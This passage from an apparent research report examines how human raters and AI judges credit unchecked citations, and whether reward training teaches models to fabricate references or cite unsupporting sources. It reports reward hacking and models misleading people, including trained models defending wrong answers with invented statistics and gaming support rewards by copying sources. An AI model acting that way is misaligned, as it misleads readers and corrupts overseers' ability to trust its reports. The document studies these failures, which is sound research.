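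The next day, the firm filed a corrected brief that removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For instance, it still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. The decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. Without the quotation marks, readers could no longer find the error by searching for exact words and had to read the decision. The court eventually ordered the signer to pay $2,500.

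### Accepted conference papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 after three to five experts reviewed each one. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of them and found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. The conference took place in December, and GPTZero's findings were public by early February 2026.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 references. Two thirds were entirely invented, including an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real group of authors credited with a title they never wrote. One paper cited "Firstname Lastname and Others".

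Some of the references had working identifiers that led to different papers, so a reader who only checked that the link opened would have missed the fault. Ansari found that this was the main fault in four and a secondary one in another 29.

One invented reference had already appeared in an early version of another paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there during training, but an author could also have copied it by hand. An invented reference can become harder to recognize once a second paper cites it.

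Other conferences have had the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

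These papers are weaker evidence about the effect of citations than they may seem. The reviewers didn't catch the invented references, but they may never have looked at them, because reviewers judge a paper mainly on its methods and results. Their approval therefore doesn't show that the references persuaded them.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero's findings and complaints from organizations named in the report exposed errors in it. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report described their AI use incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

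GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists all 45 references. Only five were accurate, 28 had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether the likely source supported the report's claims in the 33 cases where it could identify one. Combining the two lists gives this result:

| References | Support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
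| 5 accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 with false details | 11 | 5 | 12 |

An accurate reference therefore did not guarantee that the source supported the claim, and many flawed references led to pages that did. The numbers are small and some labels are debatable. For example, one source got only "partial support" because GPTZero considered it poor in quality. But in other cases the mismatch is clear, as when the report described AI agents at a Japanese railway and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

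It is not publicly known who at KPMG approved the references. Based on the errors, GPTZero suspects that nobody there checked them. Meanwhile, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated claims from the report, and chatbots had cited it.

| Text | Who approved it | What exposed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware brief | The signing lawyer, after a junior attorney and a paralegal had checked it | Opposing lawyers | 5 days |
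| 53 NeurIPS papers | Their authors and three to five reviewers each | An automated scan | About two months after the conference, at most |
| KPMG report | KPMG, which published it | GPTZero and the organizations described | About 8 months |

The brief was probably exposed fastest because the other side's lawyers had a strong reason to read the cited cases. Raters who compare AI answers have no such opponent to check the sources.

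### From single cases to rates

Cases like these show that review can fail, but not how often. They become known only when someone finds the error, and nobody counts the texts in which reviewers caught an invented reference before publication. Even a fall in the number of known cases is hard to interpret. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that a public database added 462 court cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Its creator, Damien Charlotin, attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. It could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot.

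An audit of a whole body of literature can do better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT:

invented share = share without a match now − share without a match before

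By August 2025, the share of invented references was between 0.2 and 0.4% in three of the four collections and 1.9% in the fourth, a repository for social science and law. The team estimates 146,932 invented references in these collections for 2025. The method misses real titles with false authors, so the true number is probably higher.

The team also estimated how many invented references get past review. About 79% of those in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv passed its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In 2,241 biology preprints that later appeared in journals, about 85% of the invented references were still in the published version. The share that journals miss overall may be lower, because the sample excludes papers that one journal rejected over their references and no other journal published.

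## Whether AI judges are swayed by references

Developers now collect many ratings from language models instead of people, because a model can compare thousands of answers cheaply. These AI judges either choose between two answers, as a voter would, or act as reward models. Usually a judge receives only the question and the answers. It may recognize a well-known paper from its training, but it can't check the contents of an unfamiliar page without opening the link. If references sway it, training on its ratings rewards unsupported citations, just as training on hasty human votes would.

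### Early tests with fake citations

The first tests added invented references to answers and checked whether the verdicts changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues used this method in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), which compared people with AI judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues credit that work with showing that fabricated citations can make AI judges less accurate. They call this effect authority bias and measured it in six judges.

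Each judge chose between two answers in 150 pairs. A language model then added a made-up book, web address or quotation to one of the answers, and the judge chose again. In one illustration, the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 cites page 143 of an imaginary book on comparing decimals. Because judges sometimes change their minds about identical pairs, the team also measured how often that happened:

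| Judge | Verdicts changed after a fake citation | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

With 150 pairs, the figures for fake citations have standard errors of three to four points. The effect on ChatGPT is clear, but the differences for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 could be due to chance. The figures also count every changed verdict, including any that moved away from the answer with the citation.

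Fake web addresses changed fewer verdicts than fake books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because addresses are short and familiar to the models. If so, the links in AI search answers may sway a judge less than a scholarly reference list does.

Some judges gave the fake citations as a reason for their choice, so a developer could have found the problem by reading their explanations. But explanations don't reveal the influence of every cue. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labeled answers as recent or old, or as written by an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. The labels changed verdicts, but the judges' explanations almost never mentioned them.

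### Newer judges and reward models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested how often signs of authority turn an AI judge's correct verdicts into wrong ones. They took pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. A language model rewrote the worse answer to include citations or other signs of authority, and removed such signs from the better one. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 28.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.6% for o4-mini and 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

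Reward models also varied in how much references swayed them. Two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reversed about 3.5% of their correct verdicts, and an older one called GRM reversed 12.4%. Attractive formatting swayed the Skywork models more, reversing 20 to 22% of their correct verdicts.

These rates may be too low for strong judges. To check that the rewriting had not changed which answer was better, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the new pairs and kept only the 380 of 500 where it agreed with the original human choice. The rewriting had probably spoiled some of the discarded pairs, but the filter would also have removed pairs in which the citations fooled Gemini.

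A harder test gave much worse results for more recent models. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about popular misconceptions. They added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. In another test from the same collection, they worded the wrong answers confidently and the right ones hesitantly. These are the shares of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer:

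| Judge | Confident wording | Fake citations and jargon | Fake citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered pairs, so the table doesn't directly measure how much the citations lowered it. But the first column suggests that the judges usually knew the right answer to this kind of question. Not knowing the answer therefore can't explain most of the errors in the second column, where Gemma did about as well as chance. Part of the drop may be due to the jargon, which the test didn't separate from the citations.

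All three models did better when their instructions included a warning describing authority bias. Asking a judge to criticize its own verdict afterwards helped less. Of the 106 pairs Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism corrected 28. In its self-criticism, the model typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

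The gain from the warning is hard to interpret because only wrong answers had citations. A judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. Researchers would also have to test right answers with genuine citations to find out whether warnings make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more likely to reject any answer with references.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models trained to reason at length still showed authority bias, though on factual questions they resisted biases better than ordinary models did.

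### Citations in scientific answers

Fake-citation tests use extreme cases. To study ordinary cited answers, Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same SciArena and ResearchQA answer pairs that researchers had judged. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained as a reward model. The models were told to consider accuracy and "appropriate use of citations", but they could not open the sources. Each model judged every pair in both orders, because the order of two answers can affect the verdict.

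The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning in SciArena, in percentage points, for a lead of one standard deviation:

| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
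| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) | +9.2 |

All four judges favored answers that drew on a wider range of sources, and did so more strongly than the human researchers. Their responses to the number of citations differed. An answer one standard deviation higher on both measures would gain about 5 points with Llama (7.5 − 2.1) but lose about 6 with Skywork-Critic (7.0 − 12.8). Replacing one judge with the other could therefore train a model to do the opposite. As with the human votes, these figures are only correlations.

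Skywork-Critic's preference against extra citations also shows that a trained reward model need not reward quantity. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a deliberately naive judge that does reward it, using only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues look. The judge preferred answers from a finished assistant to those from the raw language model behind it in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 of 904 were ties, so quantity explained nearly all of the preference. No developer is known to use such a judge, but the result shows how easily one could reward citations without checking them.

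In ResearchQA, people penalized answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. The AI judges showed no comparable penalty, although they could have found the mismatch without opening any sources.

### Four ways to damage a reference list

Hou and colleagues then changed references directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. For each of 169 ResearchQA pairs, they picked one answer at random and altered its reference list without touching the text. They made four kinds of change, each in a separate test:

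- They replaced every publication year with a future year.
- They replaced every year with a wrong year from the past.
- They shuffled the words within each title.
- They swapped the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

Each of the first three changes reduced all four judges' preference for the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links reduced it by 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork-Critic. That test was also smaller, with 126 pairs, because it required answers with at least two references.

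The swapped links are arguably the worst of these faults for readers, who can usually find a paper despite a wrong year, whereas a swapped link takes them to a different source. Changes to the visible description of a source affected the judges' verdicts most, and swapped links affected them least. Training a model on those verdicts would therefore reward tidy references strongly and correct links only weakly.

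However, answers lost 2.7 to 9.2 points more for wrong past years than for future years, so the judges weren't simply penalizing obvious absurdities like a paper that can't exist yet. The models may have memorized some papers' publication dates, or old dates may have made the sources look outdated. Hou and colleagues leave open how far the judges rely on whether citations are valid. They also didn't test the most common failure found in audits, a correct link to a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim.

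### Judges that can open the sources

Web access solves part of the problem, and which part depends on what the judge looks up. In the Easterby example, a judge that checked whether each claim was true could catch the wrong cost but would accept the journey times despite their invented source. A judge that only compared claims with the cited pages would notice the invented source but accept the wrong cost.

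*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web searches help an AI judge choose the more accurate of two long answers. The researchers added factual errors to one answer in each pair. Their system split each answer into separate facts, searched the web for each one, and gave the results to the judge. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o preferred the correct answer 63% of the time without the searches and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, which included asking the judge to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without the searches and 80% with them. In this test, better instructions provided most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

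The searches also used most of the computing in the experiments. A judge without web access can compare two research reports in one step, but if each report has 30 cited claims, a judge that checks them all has to look up 60 claims first. Search results can also mislead the judge, because the system relies on the language model to evaluate whatever the search returns.

A judge that reads the cited source can check more directly whether it supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* found substantial agreement between its automated checks and the consensus of human annotators. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses verdicts from a judge that reads the cited snippets as a training reward. But judges that read the source still make mistakes, as HallOumi's error rates in the audit of medical Overviews show.

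Naboulsi's study gives the most detailed record of how a judge with web access makes mistakes. A program first looked up references in scholarly and legal databases. A language model that could search the web and open pages then examined 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. In a check of 50 citations, adding this judge raised agreement with human labels from 46% to 96%, but a judge that approved every citation would have scored 88%, because 88% of them were real.

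On a harder sample of 150 citations with more fabrications, the judge was 72% accurate, compared with 55% for approving everything. It was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, but in only 48 of the 60 where it called one fabricated. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have disagreed.

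If false alarms like these occurred in training, a model could lose reward for citing a genuine but obscure paper and learn to cite famous ones instead. Blocked pages could have a similar effect. When the judge rechecked 6,852 citations, it couldn't reach a verdict on 2.7% of them, and in at least a quarter of the medical cases it reported that a site had refused access.

The judge's standards also shifted during the work. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated. Then it skipped its checks more often, and the share rose to 49% over the next 7,500. The share remained high, at 50%, after its checking recovered, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish why. A developer who saw such a shift during training might wrongly conclude that the model had started to invent more references.

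Even with access, a judge may check only that a source exists. Naboulsi's judge could label a citation as a real work that doesn't support the claim, but it never used that label. For legal citations in particular, it tended to confirm only that a case of that name existed.

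## What training on approval of cited answers teaches a model

Raters and AI judges both give some credit for citations they haven't checked. A model trained on their verdicts could therefore learn to look well sourced without being well sourced. The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters favor cited answers whether or not the sources support them | Moderate. The public votes in *Search Arena* fit this, but the researchers' votes that Hou and colleagues studied partly contradict it. |
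| Raters seldom open the sources | Moderate for ordinary readers, thin for raters, because no project is known to have published their clicks. |
| Unsupported citations are cheap to produce | Strong where a model writes its own references, weaker where software lets it copy only real text. |
| Training finds whatever the reward pays for | Strong, mostly from other tasks. |
| Models therefore learn to look sourced | Weak. This is mainly an inference. |

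The first step depends on what raters can see. GopherCite gives one quotation with each answer. As a baseline, Menick and colleagues attached different quotations to the reference answers for 115 factual questions. Raters found the answer plausible and supported 83.5% of the time when the quotation was a passage that human annotators had chosen, 51.3% when it was the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer, 19.1% when it was the first sentence of the article, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence.

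The votes changed too. When raters compared the same answer paired with the annotators' passage and with the best-matching sentence, they preferred the sentence only 34.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The passages were usually whole paragraphs, so raters may partly have preferred more text. But people who see a quotation and are told to judge it clearly don't reward just any evidence. Visitors to *Search Arena* had only links, and their votes barely distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

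Linking to a page on the right subject takes a model little extra work, because the system's search has already returned several. To cite a page that states its claim, the model may have to search more or weaken the claim to match what the page says.

### When an unsupported citation pays

Suppose an unsupported citation gains g points of approval if nobody checks it and loses p points if a rater catches it. If raters check a share c of citations and catch every bad one they check, the average effect of adding an unsupported citation is

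(1 − c) × g − c × p

This is positive whenever c is below g / (g + p). With invented values of 8 points for the gain and 30 for the loss, the threshold is 8/38, or 21%. It moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Gain if unchecked | Loss if caught | Unsupported citations pay if raters check fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 4 | 30 | 12% |
| 16 | 30 | 35% |
| 8 | 60 | 12% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% |

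Raters may also miss some of the bad citations they check. If they notice only half, the 21% threshold doubles to 42%. In experiments with links to outside pages, people checked a source for roughly 10 to 28% of answers. The rate per citation must be lower, since an answer can have several citations. No known study has measured both the gain and the loss for the same raters, so the real threshold is unknown.

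The formula compares an unsupported citation with no citation. A model may also be able to find a good source, which gains 8 points without risk. If good sources are just as easy to find and allow equally attractive claims, citing them scores higher at any checking rate above zero. If sticking to what the sources say makes the answer less impressive and lowers its score by 2 points, the unsupported citation scores higher only when raters check fewer than 2/38, or about 5%, of citations. Between 5% and 21%, the model does best by citing good sources when it can find them and using unsupported citations otherwise.

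There is a further problem, because the model in training usually gets its score from a reward model and not directly from the raters. Suppose the reward model sees only links, and good and bad ones look alike. It can then learn only the average value of a citation, which is

g − u × c × (g + p)

where u is the share of citations that are unsupported. If that share is 30% and raters catch half of the bad ones, the average citation still adds 8 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 38 = 2.3 points. Raters would have to catch about 70% of the bad citations before citing stopped paying, and beyond that point the reward model would penalize good citations as well. Careful raters can't teach a model to prefer good sources if the reward model can't tell which citations they rejected. In practice a page's title often gives some hint, so most reward models probably do better than this.

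### Three early systems

The best-documented systems trained on ratings of cited answers are OpenAI's WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). They date from 2021 and 2022 and used much weaker models than today's. In all three, the reward model received the text of the evidence, not just a link.

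| | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Extracts the model copied while browsing | One exact quotation from a page found by Google Search | One fragment of up to 500 characters from a Google result |
| What the reward model saw | Question, answer and extracts | Question, answer and quotation | Conversation, reply and fragment |
| What it learned to predict | Overall preference | Preference, and whether the answer was plausible and supported | The same as GopherCite's |
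| Main result | Raters preferred its answers to human-written ones 56% of the time | Plausible and supported 80% of the time on factual questions, 67% on requests for explanations | Plausible and supported 78% of the time on factual turns |

WebGPT's browser saved an extract only if the model's text matched the page, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so the model could choose its evidence but not invent it. When Nakano and colleagues removed the citations, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, so they did not prefer them only because they looked well sourced.

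On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's. But Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources. For example, when asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

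The WebGPT paper also reports early signs of the selective evidence it warned about, since the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, those that took the false belief for granted seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones, although the sample was too small to be sure. The paper suggests training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

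In the WebGPT paper's most extreme example, a model that can fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model happened to do this during training, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so more often. WebGPT could not do this because it could only search and follow links.

A bad habit doesn't have to be common for optimization to find it. WebGPT's best version kept only the highest-scoring of 64 answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a model's drafts contain an impressive but misleading citation and that the reward model always ranks those drafts first. The chance that at least one of 64 drafts is of this kind is

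1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

Readers would then see the misleading citation in nearly every answer, even though the model itself had not changed.

The same kind of selection can improve citations if the reward model gives higher scores to supported answers. On factual questions, raters judged 50.4% of the first answers from a version of GopherCite without reinforcement learning to be plausible and supported. The share rose to 80.0% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers. On requests for explanations, reinforcement learning raised the share for first answers from 36.4% to 46.3%, and picking the best of 16 raised it to 66.9%.

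These gains did not extend to truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, compared with 31.0% for Gopher, the model it was built from, which gave no quotations. GopherCite's answers were more often informative (96.9% compared with 82.2%), so the shares that were both truthful and informative were almost the same, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher. Besides the answer about Red Bull, raters accepted a claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, backed by a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

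Menick and colleagues suggest that the raters knew such answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have helped. Cherry-picking is harder to fix, because a quoted study can convince someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues propose a second model that looks for quotations against the claim.

In Sparrow's training, raters chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so their choices taught the reward model when a reply should include evidence as well as which replies were better. According to Glaese and colleagues, the reward model gave high scores to factual answers with clearly supporting evidence and lower scores to answers with unnecessary or poor evidence. It had therefore learned to reward more than the appearance of evidence.

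Reinforcement learning did not make Sparrow cite more often on turns where raters wanted evidence. When the system picked the best of eight replies, it gave evidence on 91% of these turns before reinforcement learning and 84% afterwards. Raters found about the same share of the replies with evidence plausible and supported, at 76% before and 78% after. This is only a rough check on whether training makes a model cite more, because the figures leave out turns where raters did not want evidence and so can't show whether needless citations increased.

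Sparrow's developers worried that citations could sway raters. When they measured how often people preferred each version, they compared three replies at a time, because with only two, raters might default to the one with evidence, or the one without, instead of thinking carefully. They also warned that a supported answer can be false and said they had not studied whether the sources were trustworthy. Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial advice that its rules prohibited, and sometimes even to support stereotypes.

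Raters and reward models both see the evidence in these systems, so the results don't show what happens when a model is rewarded for links whose contents neither has seen.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Other systems have learned from reward models to produce output that looks good but isn't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists several cases, including a model that learned from votes on a question-and-answer website to write longer answers of lower quality. All three systems were trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

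Wen and colleagues tested whether this training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In their main task, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. They trained it in two experiments, one using a reward model based on careful human judgments of such arguments and the other using a reward model based on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena. In a third experiment, they used programming problems and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

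People then judged answers from before and after training. The question-answering judges were 35 experienced readers with three minutes per question, and the programming judges were 10 students with ten minutes per program. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose:

| | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
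| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it overstates the effect across all answers. If correctness did not change, the increase in wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers, is half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate. That is about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers accepted per hundred in the three experiments.

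The model defended its wrong answers with invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterwards people found it more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported its answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even judges who tried to check.

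Wen and colleagues measured how convincing the model's wrong answers were overall, not how often it invented or cherry-picked evidence, so smoother logic could account for much of the increase. The time limit also mattered, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

Another model, trained with a reward based on the correct answers, became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

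Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they conclude that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

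The failed replication covers only one setting, so it doesn't refute the other experiments, but the criticism of the code applies more widely. If that criticism is right, the original figures show what a model can learn from a badly flawed reward, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. The figures are too uncertain to use as an estimate for today's AI systems.

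### The closest direct test

Naboulsi studied citations directly, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare raw language models with later versions of the same models that had received further training, such as learning from human preferences. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the raw models to 56.7% in the versions with further training. The AI judge's false alarms may have inflated these rates.

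The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in trained models but not in the original raw models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

This could mean that training rewarded models for looking sourced. It could also mean that trained models are better at following instructions, including an instruction to give references they don't have. To separate inability from incentive, Naboulsi used three kinds of question:

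- questions with well-known sources, which a good model should be able to recall
- questions with real but obscure sources, which it probably can't recall
- questions with no source at all, for which an honest model would have to give none

A model that invents references only because it can't recall real ones should behave much the same on the last two kinds. Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. The first analysis had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size and the larger one 83%, so the result counts against the prediction without ruling it out. Naboulsi concludes that reward may cause the fabrication but that this is unproven.

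The study also measures only invented references. A model could stop inventing sources and still learn to cite real pages that don't support its claims.

Naboulsi discusses an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 80 tasks whose rewards they knew to be exploitable. They flagged attempts to please the grader in 27% of episodes, but the model still scored as well as before on many of their standard behavior tests. This supports the general claim that models learn to exploit rewards, and it suggests that routine testing can miss the change. However, the researchers chose the tasks for their flaws, and the experiment did not involve citations.

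No AI laboratory is known to have published, in 2025 or 2026, a comparison of how often a model cited sources, and how often those sources supported its claims, before and after it was trained on approval. The link between such training and unsupported citations in today's products is therefore an inference. Measuring it would require training copies of one model with rewards that differ only in how they treat citations.

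### Why rewarding citations may still be better

Even if training on approval teaches a model to add some citations that don't support its claims, removing the reward for citations could make answers worse, because a model that cites usually has to search, and searching helps. In a test by Nakano and colleagues, GPT-3 answered trivia questions with 69.5% accuracy when it had WebGPT's answers to work from and 58.7% when it didn't. This version of WebGPT was trained only to imitate people, so the gain came from searching and not from training on approval.

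Sparrow's users gained in a similar way. Glaese and colleagues judged 63% of its answers fully true, compared with 44% for an untrained version that never searched. Sixty-nine percent of users called Sparrow trustworthy, compared with 54% for the other version. Trust therefore rose by 15 points as accuracy rose by 19. The comparison covers only 100 conversations per system, and it doesn't separate the effects of searching from those of training.

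Citations also give raters something to check. Nakano and colleagues collected references because people can compare a claim with a source more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can judge whether the claim is true. Without references, raters would have to rely more on fluency and confidence, which a model can also fake. Raters do penalize errors they can see. GopherCite's raters penalized irrelevant quotations, and the researchers in Hou's study penalized mismatched reference lists.

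A reward for citing can lower the quality of the average citation and still increase the number of claims that readers can verify. These are invented results for two models that each make 100 claims:

| | Claims with a citation | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewarded for citing | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Rewarded for citing | 90 | 54 | 36 |

Citation precision falls from 80% to 60%, but recall rises from 16% to 54%. With the second model, readers who open every source can confirm 38 more claims, but readers who open none see 36 claims with misleading citations instead of four. The harm depends on whether readers would have believed those claims anyway. Many might have, since participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues gave high trust ratings even to uncited answers.

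## Rewards that pay for support instead of citing

Raters and reward models that don't see the cited pages can't reward support. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, AI judges had strong preferences about citations even though they couldn't open any of the sources. A developer can instead base part of the reward on what the sources contain. Models trained this way cite more accurately on automatic tests, but they also learn new shortcuts. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that a simple reward for support taught a model to copy its sources and write very little of its own.

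### From a citation to a score

To compute a support reward, a program splits the answer into claims and fetches the cited passages, as in an automatic audit. A checker, usually another language model, then judges whether the passages support each claim. The answer earns points for supported claims, and fewer or none for claims that lack a necessary citation or cite something irrelevant. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

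*DEEPRUBRIC* gives a complete formula, adapted from *DR Tulu*. Each claim gets two marks. Its recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. Its precision is 0 if the citation is irrelevant and 1 otherwise. The F1 score combines the two marks, and F is the average F1 over all claims. A second term, S, scores the form of the citations:

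S = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

citation reward = 0.6F + 0.4S

Q is the share of citations that lead to a page the agent retrieved, reduced if some cited claims are only fragments. The term d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and n is the number of different sources divided by six, capped at 1.

Suppose two answers discuss Easterby's bus lane. The first makes six claims and cites a different page about the lane for each, but none of the pages contains the claim it is cited for. The second makes two claims, each with a citation that supports it, and ends with a sentence that needs no citation. We assume that d is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second.

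| | Six citations, no support | Two citations, both sound |
|---|---|---|
| Support, F | 0 | 1 |
| Form, S | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Citation reward | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The sound answer scores much higher, but the unsupported answer still gets 0.40, while the same claims with no citations would presumably get nothing. The citation reward makes up 20% of the full reward, and a separate format reward adds 0.04 for having any citations in the text. Well-formed citations can therefore add up to 0.12 points out of 1 (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.04), as much as support can (0.2 × 0.6). Multiplying S by F instead of adding them would remove the 0.08 that citations can add without supporting the claims, but the 0.04 from the format reward would remain.

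The checker's instructions also allow a rating of "fully supported" when the source backs most of the information in a statement, so a statement with one wrong number could get full marks.

### Two earlier designs

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on about 3,000 questions with five passages each. The model had first learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT. It then gained 0.2 points for each expected fact in its answer, each sentence that its cited passages supported and each relevant citation, and lost 0.2 for each failure.

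On open-ended questions, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%, well above ChatGPT's 50.9% and 47.6%. The share of expected facts that appeared in the answers fell from 12.0% to 11.5%. On questions that asked for a list, the citations barely improved.

The model did worse on whatever the reward left out. In versions trained on one type of question at a time, removing the citation rewards lowered recall on open-ended questions from 61.3% to 41.1%, and removing the reward for expected facts lowered their share in the lists from 17.5% to 12.6%.

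Huang and colleagues used the same automatic measures for training and for most of the testing, so the model may have partly learned the quirks of those measures. They also read 30 answers themselves, and their percentages imply that they found 19 citation errors, 12 of them misreadings of a passage. They noticed that the answers had become more extractive, an early sign of the copying problem.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did without a separate checker. Their reward compares how likely the model is to write a sentence when it sees only the cited text and when it sees everything else:

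reward = log P(sentence | cited text only) − log P(sentence | everything except the cited text)

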